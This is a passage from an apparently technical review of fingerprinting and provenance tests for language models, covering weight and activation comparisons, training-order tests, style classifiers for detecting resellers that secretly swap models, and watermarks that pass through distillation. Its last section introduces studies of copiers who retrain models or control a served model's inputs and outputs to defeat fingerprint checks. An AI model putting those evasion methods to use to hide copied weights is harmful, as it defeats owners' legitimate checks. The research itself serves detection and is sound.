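A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. In related models, units usually pair with the unit of the same number, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. The correlation between the paired unit numbers gives a p-value for each layer, and the tester combines these across layers. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B design and detected all 69 related pairs. For Llemma and Code Llama, the p-values against Llama 2 7B were too small for the computer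 to represent. The tester sets the false-match rate by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 5% would produce about seven false matches among the 141 unrelated pairs, but with p-values this low, a threshold of one in a billion would still detect almost all the related pairs.

Sharing training data did not cause false matches. The team trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different data order, and ran four tests at each of four points in training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, as expected for unrelated models. However, training stopped at 18 billion tokens, well short of a full run. The tests also showed that Miqu, the model leaked from Mistral in 2024, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. A positive result doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

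The guarantee covers only false matches. Someone who copies a model can cause a missed match by shuffling its units, which makes the pairing look random. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs the units twice, each time using a different set of activations, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Any shuffle must reorder both sets in the same way, so it does not change whether they agree. The test's false-match rate has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were close to what a true p-value would give, and it detected every related pair. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

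### Products that cancel a reordering

HuRef deals with shuffling by comparing products of weight matrices. In the attention part of a layer, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, two matrices called *W*_Q and *W*_K share a set of internal dimensions. If someone reorders those dimensions with a permutation matrix *P*, the product of the two matrices stays the same:

$$(W_QP)(W_KP)^{\top}=W_QPP^{\top}W_K^{\top}=W_QW_K^{\top}$$

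Multiplying by the model's token embeddings on both sides also cancels a reordering of the main activations. The owner computes several such products, known as invariant terms, for each model and compares them using cosine similarity. But a product combines the changes to all its factors, so heavy fine-tuning can alter it more than it alters the individual weights.

### Comparing how models represent the same questions

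Instead of the weights, a tester can compare the activations they produce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, ran 200 questions through both models and recorded the activations for the last token of each question at layer 18. The order and number of units may differ between models, so the method doesn't compare the activations directly. It measures how similar each pair of questions looks inside one model, does the same for the other, and checks whether the two patterns agree. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of questions *i* and *j* inside the first model, which is the dot product of their activations after subtracting each unit's average, and let *L*ᵢⱼ be the same for the second model. The score is

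$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the two tables of similarities and runs from 0 to 1. In the original tests, models derived from Llama 2 7B averaged 0.997 and unrelated models averaged 0.222.

Later tests have not reproduced that wide gap. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, applied REEF to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.72, and all scored above 0.5, REEF's threshold for a match.

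Part of the problem is statistical. Tang and colleagues generated two sets of random activations with 8,192 dimensions for 200 questions, and the CKA between them was 0.976. With far more dimensions than questions, any two random rows are almost perpendicular, so every question seems equally unlike every other in both sets, which makes CKA high. For *n* questions and *d* random dimensions, the score is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), which gives 0.976 here. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

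The correction helped much less with real models, where unrelated pairs still averaged 0.65 and related ones 0.80. Tang and colleagues think models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. When they replaced the weights of the seven base models with random numbers, the average corrected similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore added to the resemblance, but most of it remained without training.

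REEF can still help an owner rank candidate parents. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 suspect models, with candidates that included close relatives of the true parent. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21.

### Attention shifts and changes between layers

Two methods from 2026 look for features that are more specific to descent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, use pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each part of the model that computes attention, they subtract one attention table from the other:

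$$\Delta A=\tilde A-A$$

The researchers summarise each difference by its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns, and compare the two models' summaries using CKA. Using these differences instead of ordinary attention tables raised the similarity score with the parent model, Llama 2 7B, from 0.51 to about 0.99 for Code Llama and from 0.29 to about 0.99 for Llemma.

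The method of Tang and colleagues, TrFP, follows how the activations change from layer to layer. If *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation list for a question after *l* layers, the method records three numbers at each layer:

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|},\qquad \delta^{(l)}=\rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)},\qquad e^{(l)}=\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\|$$

For each layer, TrFP measures how much the layer changes the activations in relative terms, how that change compares with the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. All three measures depend only on lengths, so reordering the units doesn't change them. TrFP then subtracts the average across questions at each layer, rescales the numbers, and takes the cosine between the two models' results.

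### What survives fine-tuning and pruning

Tang and colleagues tested all these measures on models derived from Llama 2 7B. The last row of the table gives the average for unrelated pairs in their larger test of seven other model families.

| Suspect model | Further training (tokens) | Cosine of weights | HuRef terms | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
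| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B | None (pruned only) | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | None (pruned only) | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
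| *Average unrelated pair* | | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A similarity score means little without the scores of unrelated models for comparison. Llemma's cosine similarity of 0.51 is close to the usual threshold of 0.5, but it is strong evidence of descent because unrelated pairs average only 0.03. REEF's score of 0.63 for a pruned derivative passes the threshold, yet it is below the average for unrelated models. HuRef's invariant terms fail on Code Llama and Llemma, whose scores are close to those of unrelated models.

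The pruning that produced Sheared-Llama removed whole units and layers, so the remaining weights no longer line up with the originals and plain cosine similarity is useless. Other pruning methods set individual weights to zero and leave the rest in place. In the tests in *REEF*, three Llama 2 models pruned that way scored at least 0.94 on every measure.

In the larger test, Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the plain cosine and HuRef made no false matches and found 92% and 94% of the related pairs, respectively, though the cosine test left out quantized models. REEF and AttnDiff found every related pair, but REEF also matched every unrelated one and AttnDiff matched 71% of them. TrFP made no errors, but the pairs come from only seven families and many are near-duplicates, so its 672 correct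 rejections are weaker evidence than 672 independent ones would be. The test also favours TrFP by using the same threshold for every method, because a lower one for the cosine might have found more related pairs without adding false matches.

*ATTNDIFF* reports better results for its own method, with an AUC of 0.988 on 36 derivatives and 33 unrelated models. However, its precision at a threshold of 0.25 implies that it falsely matched eight of the 33 unrelated models. At 0.9 it made no false matches but missed eight derivatives. A model owner would need to calibrate the threshold on many unrelated models, including recent ones.

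Results for the older measures also vary between papers. For the cosine similarity between the weights of WizardMath and Llama 2 7B, *REEF* reports 0.025, while Tang and colleagues found 0.9996 and *ATTNDIFF* reports 0.9965. The low figure probably comes from comparing mismatched weights. If the derivative has one extra token in its vocabulary, joining all the weights into a single list shifts everything after the extra row, so the comparison pairs the wrong numbers. Tang and colleagues matched up corresponding weights first. They also found lower scores for REEF's own measure, between 0.42 and 0.67 for five of the six Sheared-Llama models for which *REEF* reports at least 0.93.

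### Quantization and merging

Quantization changes each weight only slightly, so it does little harm to a natural fingerprint. TrFP's average similarity was 0.88 for three models quantized with GPTQ, a common method. Tang and colleagues could not compute the plain cosine similarity for these models, but only because the compressed storage format doesn't match the original.

The usual merging test uses EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese mathematics model merged from three parents. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with each parent's, REEF scores between 0.94 and 0.96, and TrFP averages 0.81. However, all three parents are fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so another Mistral 7B fine-tune that took no part in the merge might score nearly as well. The results support common descent from Mistral 7B, but to prove that a particular parent went into the merge, an owner would need to compare how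 each model differs from that base.

Models that handle both images and text raise a similar difficulty, since many developers build them on the same language model. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that language-model fingerprints can mistake one such product for another because they correctly match the shared language model. Their method instead uses how text tokens attend to the image, a behavior that each developer trains separately.

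### Traces of the order of the training data

Models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test of descent that doesn't need the suspect's weights. The owner takes a sample of its training examples *x*ᵢ, each with its position *t*ᵢ in the training run, and obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. As in *EverTracer*, a reference model corrects for texts that are easy to predict. The owner divides by the probability from an unrelated model, then computes the rank correlation with training order:

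$$\phi=\rho\!\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\;t_i\right)$$

If the owner shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model cannot reflect that order, even if its developer used the same texts. The false-match rate is therefore known exactly, as in the first test by Zhu and colleagues. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing with enough examples. Chance alone gives a correlation of about 1/√*n* for *n* examples, so with a million examples a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the typical chance value.

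Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published their training data in order. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace was still detectable in an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the tested pass through the data. Its p-value was below one in 10,000, though the test needed 256 million tokens of queries. The method also revealed an apparent labelling error, since a Pythia model documented as trained on deduplicated data had almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates.

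When a service returns only text, the owner can estimate the probabilities from its answers, and Kuditipudi and colleagues still obtained low p-values with these estimates. Testing is harder if the owner can't send queries and has only text that the suspect has already published. One test for this case looks for phrases from the training data and needed more than a million tokens to give a median p-value below 0.05. Another repeats the last part of the owner's training run on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model assigns the suspect's text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. It needed only a few hundred tokens, but in experiments with very small models it lost its power once the suspect had fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

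All these tests require the owner to know the order of its training data. Many developers keep their data secret for commercial or copyright reasons, which prevents outsiders from checking the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Recognising a model by its writing

Style is the easiest natural fingerprint to collect. A classifier trained on answers from several models can often identify which one wrote a new text. Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable substitute. In one recent test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

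That test comes from *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), a study of resellers that offer cheap access to expensive models. A dishonest reseller can send the first four turns of a conversation to the model the customer is paying for and the rest to a cheaper one. In eight-turn conversations this saves 52% to 61% of the cost, because the customer's software resends the whole history with every turn. The cheaper model also picks up the style of the earlier answers, which disguises the switch.

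With thresholds set to flag about 5% of honest replies, a classifier detected DeepSeek 97% of the time when it wrote the whole conversation, but only 72% when it took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Detection of Claude Haiku 5.5, made by the same company as Sonnet, fell from 87% to 54%. When GPT-6.1 Sol was the original model, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%. Training the classifier on conversations that switched models partway through raised detection of DeepSeek in place of Sonnet to 83%, but did not improve detection of MiniMax M3, a substitute that was not in the training set.

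Tian traced the effect to style by changing the conversation history while keeping the customer's next request the same. When another model restated the earlier answers in its own words, the substitute lost much of its resemblance to Sonnet or Sol. When a third model rewrote them in its style, the substitute drifted towards that third model. Copying did not cause the resemblance, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences appeared in the history.

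Testers can get around this disguise by asking the model to flip a coin or pick a random digit, since each model has characteristic biases. Such questions detected every substitute, before and after the change. But a long conversation also alters the genuine model's answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of cases after a long history. In long sessions, a threshold set on fresh conversations would wrongly flag the genuine Gemma as a substitute every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time.

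Both errors come from comparing a reply that depends on the history with a reference that doesn't. Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same history to the official model four times, then ranks the reseller's reply and the four official ones by how closely they match the official model's style. If the reseller is serving the official model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it comes last one time in five. Because a single last place is weak evidence, LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns into one p-value. Four last places in a row would happen by chance in only one in 625 sessions.

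On Sonnet and Sol with six substitute pairings, LINEUP detected 81% of dishonest sessions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest ones. Each audit took 16 calls to the official model and cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. Much of the improvement over a single reply comes from testing four turns. A classifier given the same four turns, with its threshold set on honest sessions from the same period, detected 77%. LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need those honest sessions, which an outside tester seldom has. It does need official answers collected at the same time. In an earlier run, where they were collected two to four days later, it wrongly flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

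LINEUP tests whether a service is running a particular official model. It would also reject a fine-tuned derivative whose style had changed, so a negative result doesn't show whether the service's model descends from the official one. Style can also mislead an owner looking for derivatives, because a model can resemble another without having inherited any of its weights, most obviously when it was distilled from that model.

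### Access to the weights

Natural fingerprints do not reduce model quality and need no preparation, except that the training-order test requires a record of the data order. Their weakness is access, because REEF, AttnDiff, TrFP and the tests by Zhu and colleagues all require the suspect model's weights or activations. Anyone can run them on a published model, as critics of Huawei's Pangu did in 2025, but the operator of a private service can refuse access.

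The developer of a suspect model could submit a fingerprint instead of the weights. Zeng and colleagues propose that developers extract the invariant terms themselves. TrFP's fingerprint for Llama 2 7B is less than 0.1 MB, compared with about 27,000 MB for the weights. Someone would still have to verify that the fingerprint came from the model the service runs, since a dishonest operator could submit one from an unrelated model.

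## What survives distillation

In distillation, only text passes from the teacher to the student. A fingerprint can reach the student only if it shows in the teacher's ordinary answers, and most of the fingerprints described so far do not. Distillation is the main way to copy a closed model, whose weights are private. In September 2026, three US agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of copying models this way on an industrial scale.

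### Why most fingerprints stay behind

Suppose an owner has planted ten trigger-response pairs. A distiller (the developer who trains the student) could send a million questions about mathematics, law and programming without sending any of the triggers, so the student's training data would contain none of the planted responses. The student will then respond to a trigger as any unrelated model would. A plain-language trigger, like those in Chain & Hash, might turn up among the distiller's questions by accident, but it would be only one of a million training examples.

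Natural fingerprints in the weights fail under distillation because learning to imitate the teacher's text does not put the student's hidden units in the teacher's order.

Huang and colleagues tested whether fingerprints survive distillation in models that handle both images and text. They distilled each of four teachers into each of four smaller students on each of four datasets, giving 64 models, and applied seven existing fingerprint tests. Four inspect a model's internals and three use only its outputs. All seven had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51 on the distilled models, no better than guessing. HuRef had an AUC of 0.98 in the same study on models that people had fine-tuned, merged, pruned or quantized, but only 0.49 on the distilled ones.

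One published result seems to contradict this, but it is really about fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that AttnDiff, their test based on shifts in attention, gave four distilled models similarity scores of at least 0.987, and they conclude that its fingerprints largely survive distillation. However, they compared each student with the base model that supplied its starting weights, not with its teacher. DeepSeek made one of the students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on answers from its own model, DeepSeek-R1. The student's score of 0.99 links it to Alibaba's model and gives no information about DeepSeek's, so an investigator who took the match as a sign of the teacher would name the wrong company. The plain cosine similarity between the student's weights and Qwen2.5-14B's was just as high.

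### What the student can learn

A student can learn anything that appears regularly in the teacher's answers. Training lowers the student's average loss on those answers. If *p*_T and *p*_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer *y*, and the distiller samples the answers from the teacher, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(y)\right]=H(p_T)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

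The first term on the right, the entropy, measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they are equal. If the teacher writes "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30% of the time in a given context, the loss is lowest when the student does the same. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that training only on the teacher's sampled answers moves the student, on average, toward matching the teacher's full probabilities.

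Distillation passes a deliberate preference from teacher to student in the same way as an accidental one. Some planted fingerprints might therefore survive distillation if they show in ordinary answers. For example, Sun and colleagues trained a model to use secret sentence structures in its answers to mathematics problems. Those structures would end up in the training data of anyone who distilled the model using such answers.

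### Following a watermark into the student

The green-and-red output watermark shows most clearly how a mark can pass to a student. In a typical version, half of the vocabulary is green, and the secret key and the last two tokens determine which half. After "the cat", "sat" might be green and "slept" red, while after "a cat" the colors could be reversed. The software adds a bonus *δ* to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds by *e*^δ.

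The distiller then trains the student on this text. In it, "sat" follows "the cat" more often than it otherwise would, so the student learns to prefer "sat" there without having the key. The student learns such preferences only partly, and only for pairs of tokens that occur in its data, so its watermark is weaker. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work by Sander and colleagues with showing that watermarks pass to students in this weaker form.

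To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the beginnings of many texts, records the next token it picks after each one and uses the key to count the green tokens. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green, an unrelated model should pick about *γT* green tokens out of *T*. When the suspect picks *g*, the usual test statistic is

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of chance variation in the count. Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and the student picks green tokens 52% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, *z* is (5,200 − 5,000)/√2,500, or 4.0. Over 1,000 tokens, it is (520 − 500)/√250, or about 1.3. By chance, *z* reaches 4 about once in 32,000 tests and 1.3 about once in ten, so the same bias is strong evidence over 10,000 tokens but very weak evidence over 1,000. Because *z* grows with the square root of *T*, a bias half as large needs four times as many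 tokens to reach the same *z*.

The formula assumes that the tokens are independent. If the test includes "the cat" fifty times, the green list is the same each time and the repeats add little new evidence. Xu and colleagues therefore use each two-token context only once. They also replace *z* with a more cautious formula for the p-value,

$$p=e^{-2n(\hat g-\gamma)^2}$$

where *ĝ* is the share of green tokens among *n*. In the example, this gives about one in 3,000 for 10,000 tokens and 0.45 for 1,000. The formula also works for a tester who has the student's weights and can compute the exact probability of a green token in each context instead of sampling one.

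This test's false-match rate depends on the randomness of the key, not on what other models are like. An unrelated model's word choices have no connection with the key, even if its style closely resembles the teacher's. Xu and colleagues checked this with 100 students trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher, and at every threshold the share of false matches stayed within the limit set by the p-value. Most natural fingerprints lack this advantage, because the tester has to estimate their false-match rate from a sample of unrelated models that may not be typical.

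### Marking the tokens that teach the most

A watermark strong enough to reach the student can make the teacher's answers worse, because it favours green tokens whether or not they fit. Antidistillation fingerprinting, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps the green list and the test but varies how strongly it favours each token depending on how much a student would learn from it. The owner doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so a small public model serves as a proxy.

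Let *q*ₜ be the proxy's probability for token *t*, and *L* the total probability it gives to all green tokens. The ideal push is a product of two gradients:

$$\Delta_t=\nabla\log q_t\cdot\nabla L$$

The same kind of product determines whether fine-tuning disturbs a planted pair. Here, a large positive value means that a student trained on *t* would also become more likely to choose green tokens. Computing the product for every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so the researchers assume that changes to different tokens' scores are independent and equally easy to learn. The rule then becomes

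$$\Delta_t=q_t\left(\mathbf{1}[t\text{ is green}]-L\right)$$

The software multiplies this value by a strength *λ* and adds the result to the token's score. This raises the scores of likely green tokens, lowers those of likely red ones, and hardly changes those of unlikely tokens. The simplification is exact only if training updates just the proxy's final layer.

Suppose the teacher is adding two numbers and assigns 99% probability to the correct next digit, which is red, and 1% to a wrong digit, which is green. The ordinary watermark with *δ* = 5 raises the wrong digit's probability to 60%. If the proxy agrees with the teacher, the new rule with *λ* = 64 raises it to about 3%. At these settings, the two methods reduce the teacher's overall accuracy by similar amounts. Where two words are equally likely, both methods raise the green word's probability above 99%. The new rule therefore puts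 most of the mark in places where the teacher had more than one likely word.

The teacher was a reasoning model with 7 billion weights for school mathematics and conversation, and a similar-sized coding model for programming tasks. The students had about 3 billion weights and came from either the proxy's family or the Llama family. In one mathematics comparison at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 for the new method and 0.09 for the ordinary watermark. In the hardest test, the student and proxy came from different families, and the owner had neither the student's weights nor its exact training text. The new method detected 55 of 100 marked students with no false matches among 100 unmarked ones, and the ordinary watermark detected 24.

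The teacher still lost a lot of accuracy. With the mark at the strength used in that test, it solved 67% of the school mathematics problems. It solved about 80% with a weaker mark, so the stronger one reduced its accuracy by at least a sixth. Javaheri and colleagues, writing about a related defence, judge that losing even a tenth would probably be too much for a commercial service.

Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the answers they send to accounts suspected of distilling, so that other customers would notice nothing. However, the student's training data may then contain both marked and unmarked answers. In their tests on such mixtures, detection weakened as the marked share fell, and at very small shares the new method lost its advantage. Those tests also used a stronger mark, with which the teacher solved only 52% of the problems.

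Detection is much easier with the student's actual training text. Xu and colleagues treat having this text as an unrealistic best case, but an owner that logs a suspicious account's traffic might have a good part of it. When the student was the same model as the proxy, marked answers hardly lowered the accuracy it reached after training, so the mark may not alert the distiller and gives it little reason to stop.

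### A habit of asking questions

Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, put the mark in the teacher's behavior rather than its choice of tokens. They gave the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a hidden system prompt telling it to end each answer with a question about the user's situation or purpose. In a second version, only about a fifth of the answers had such a question. In a third, the same fifth contained advice related to the user's aim instead of a question, such as a sentence starting "In practice, this works best when".

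A preliminary test used two models from one family. After training on marked answers, the student ended 450 of 452 replies with a question mark, compared with 23 of 452 for a student trained on unmarked answers. The main experiment used three small base models from different developers. The team trained each on about 3,000 of the teacher's answers, repeated this with three random seeds, and gave every student the same 561 questions. They used another language model to classify whether each reply contained the mark, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. The table gives the share of replies with the mark or, for the unmarked version, the share that ended with a question to the user.

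| Mark in the training answers | Teacher | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Question in every answer | 91% | 81% | 74% | 41% |
| Question in about a fifth | 18% | 16% | 32% | 16% |
| Advice in about a fifth | 17% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

All three marks appeared in every student. Even the advice, the weakest of the three, appeared at least four times as often as in students of the unmarked teacher. But a student's rate is a poor guide to how much marked text it learned from, since OLMo asked questions almost twice as often as its teacher had. Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation for OLMo's higher rate.

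The rates also depended on how the distiller phrased its questions and on chance. When the team reworded the questions with a paraphrasing tool before sending them to the teacher, the teacher's rate fell from 91% to 60%. Three Gemma students trained on those answers, differing only in random seed, showed the mark in 34%, 52% and 58% of their replies.

Users don't seem to mind these marks much. Twenty people each held ten-turn conversations with five versions of the assistant and rated them on a five-point scale. The unmarked version averaged 3.55, and the marked ones averaged between 3.45 and 3.75. But twenty people are too few to rule out a small loss, and the marked versions asked a question or gave advice in only 20% or 50% of their answers. The participants did not rate the version that asks a question in every answer, and that version left the clearest trace in the student models.

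False matches are a bigger problem. Many commercial assistants already end their replies with a question, for reasons unrelated to any teacher model. Yang and colleagues chose base models as students because a model already trained as an assistant might have learned the habit elsewhere, but a real suspect will usually be such a model. Without a secret key to distinguish the planted habit from the ordinary one, an owner would have to measure how often many unrelated assistants end their replies with a question.

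### Traits that pass between models with the same starting weights

The marks described so far are visible in the text to anyone who has the key or knows what to look for. Yang and colleagues also discuss a less visible route. Cloud and colleagues found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that a teacher can pass on a behavioural trait through training data whose content is unrelated to it, but only if the student shares the teacher's initialization, the weights from which training began.

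A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin with the weights *θ*₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For any input, the teacher's output moves by about *J*Δ_T, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student now takes one small step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its weights change by Δ_S = *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, and

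$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the change in the teacher, whatever the input is about, so training on the teacher's arithmetic could also move the student towards the teacher's opinions. A student that starts from other weights has a different *J*, so the result no longer holds.

This makes inherited traits a poor general test for distillation. Someone who distils a closed model through an API seldom has its starting weights. Another company's model does not share them, nor does a smaller model from the same family if it was trained separately. The test would miss all these students, so a negative result would mean very little.

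Trait inheritance might still help an owner that publishes a base model and sells answers from an improved version. A distiller who fine-tunes the published model on those answers has the right starting point to inherit the improved version's traits. Comparing weights would only show that the student descends from the base model, which the licence may well allow. An inherited trait that the base model lacks would be evidence that the student also learned from the improved version.

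### Scoring a suspect's answers with the teacher

An owner who added no marks can look for the teacher's preferences in the suspect's replies. Huang and colleagues developed DistillTrace for this. The owner sends the suspect a set of questions and uses the teacher to compute the probability *p* of every token in each reply. The owner then converts these probabilities to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and averages them over the reply.

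To correct for easy questions, the owner collects replies to the same questions from *b* unrelated reference models and subtracts their average score. For question *i*, the result is

$$\Delta_i=\bar L_T(y_i^{\text{suspect}})-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\bar L_T(y_i^{\text{reference }j})$$

where *L̄*_T is the teacher's average log-odds for a reply. If the suspect learned from the teacher, most of these differences should be positive. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones, turns them into a p-value.

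With 200 questions and four reference models, DistillTrace reached an AUC of 0.85 on the 64 students that the other seven tests had missed. This is an advance, but at a false-match rate of 1%, DistillTrace detected only 21 of the 64. The detection rate at that threshold fell to between 10% and 19% when the suspect was deployed in ordinary ways: with a system prompt, with different sampling settings or with documents retrieved to help it answer.

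The test costs less than $0.60 for 200 questions and needs only text from the suspect model. But the questions have to resemble the ones the distiller used, and the owner may have to guess what those were. A low p-value means that the teacher assigns higher probability to the suspect's replies than to those of the reference models. Distillation would cause this, but so might training data that the teacher and the suspect share and the reference models lack. Unlike the p-value for a keyed watermark, this one does not limit the rate of false accusations, so the owner has to estimate that rate by testing models whose history is known.

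### Reinforcement learning after distillation

The experiments on antidistillation fingerprinting and the question-asking marks tested the student straight after distillation, but a well-funded distiller would probably keep training it. Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B started with an average accuracy of 2.2% on three benchmarks. Distillation alone raised this to 19.8%, reinforcement learning alone to 24.3%, and the combination to 30.5%. The combination also gave the best results for the other four models they tried it on.

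They then showed that a defence can look effective after distillation but fail later. Antidistillation sampling, the method from which Xu and colleagues developed their fingerprint, distorts the teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. At settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%, the student was clearly worse after distillation. After reinforcement learning, it did almost as well as a student whose teacher had no defence. Only a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86% did the student lasting harm, because the teacher's answers had become so bad.

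The study did not test whether fingerprints or watermarks survive reinforcement learning, and it lists antidistillation fingerprinting among the methods that researchers had evaluated only without such training. The failure of the sampling defence doesn't settle the question, because that defence aims to damage the student's accuracy, which reinforcement learning directly repairs by rewarding correct answers. It puts no such direct pressure on a fingerprint or watermark, because a reward for correct mathematics doesn't depend on which of two synonyms the student uses or whether it closes with a question.

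Reinforcement learning could still weaken a mark as a side effect. Javaheri and colleagues explain that it tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which might strengthen a slight preference for green tokens or remove it, depending on which answers gain probability. A reward based on user preferences could directly strengthen or weaken a habit of asking questions.

Some developers also repeat the cycle. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek described three rounds in which it distilled data into a model, improved it with reinforcement learning and used the improved model to produce better data. A mark in the first batch of data would have to survive every round. If each of three rounds halved a bias of two percentage points, a quarter of a point would remain, and the owner would need 64 times as many tokens to reach the same *z*.

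### Several teachers, and text from the web

A distiller can also buy answers from several companies. As with merged models, several owners can each get a valid match, provided that each uses its own key, but each teacher supplies a smaller part of the training text. Suppose a student trained entirely on one owner's marked text picks green tokens 52% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, and that this bias shrinks in proportion to the share of text with that owner's mark. If the share is a quarter, the student picks green tokens 50.5% of the time, and the owner needs 160,000 tokens instead of 10,000 to reach a *z* of 4.

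Even a very strong match does not show that the suspect's developer used the teacher's service. Xu and colleagues point out that their test detects whether the student trained on any marked text, not whether it trained on particular examples. Customers put a model's answers on websites and in public code, so a developer who trains on pages collected from the web also trains on those answers. If one company distils the teacher and another trains on the resulting model's answers, the second student may also inherit a faint version of the mark, even though its developer never queried the teacher.

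Unmarked habits spread in the same ways. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often calls itself ChatGPT. It may have learned this directly from ChatGPT's answers or from the many web pages that contain them, and the habit alone is not enough to tell which.

Marking only the answers to suspicious accounts would help, since few of those answers should reach the web by other routes. An owner could also give each of these accounts its own key, so that a match would point to the account that received the text, but the owner would then be running many tests at once. With 1,000 keys, an unrelated model has about a 3% chance of reaching a *z* of 4 on at least one of them. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce that to about one in 3,500, but the owner would need over 50% more tokens to detect the same bias.

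## Studies of deliberate removal and evasion

Someone who holds a copied model can defeat a fingerprint test by retraining the model until the fingerprint is gone from its weights, or by leaving the weights alone and controlling what the service accepts and returns. The second approach is often easier because the holder runs the service and the original owner sees only its replies. Researchers have shown that both approaches work against most kinds of planted fingerprint, usually with little loss of quality.

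### Ten schemes and a hostile host

Nasery and colleagues ran the broadest test of adversarial robustness. Their attacker has the marked model's weights, sells its answers through an API and knows how the owner's scheme works, but not the secret random choices behind this owner's queries and answers. The owner can only send queries. The team marked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of about 1 and 8 billion weights with 16 or 128 fingerprints each, then measured the share of fingerprint queries that no longer produced a match. To measure how much accuracy the interference removed, they applied it to unmarked models and compared results before and after on four benchmarks covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia.

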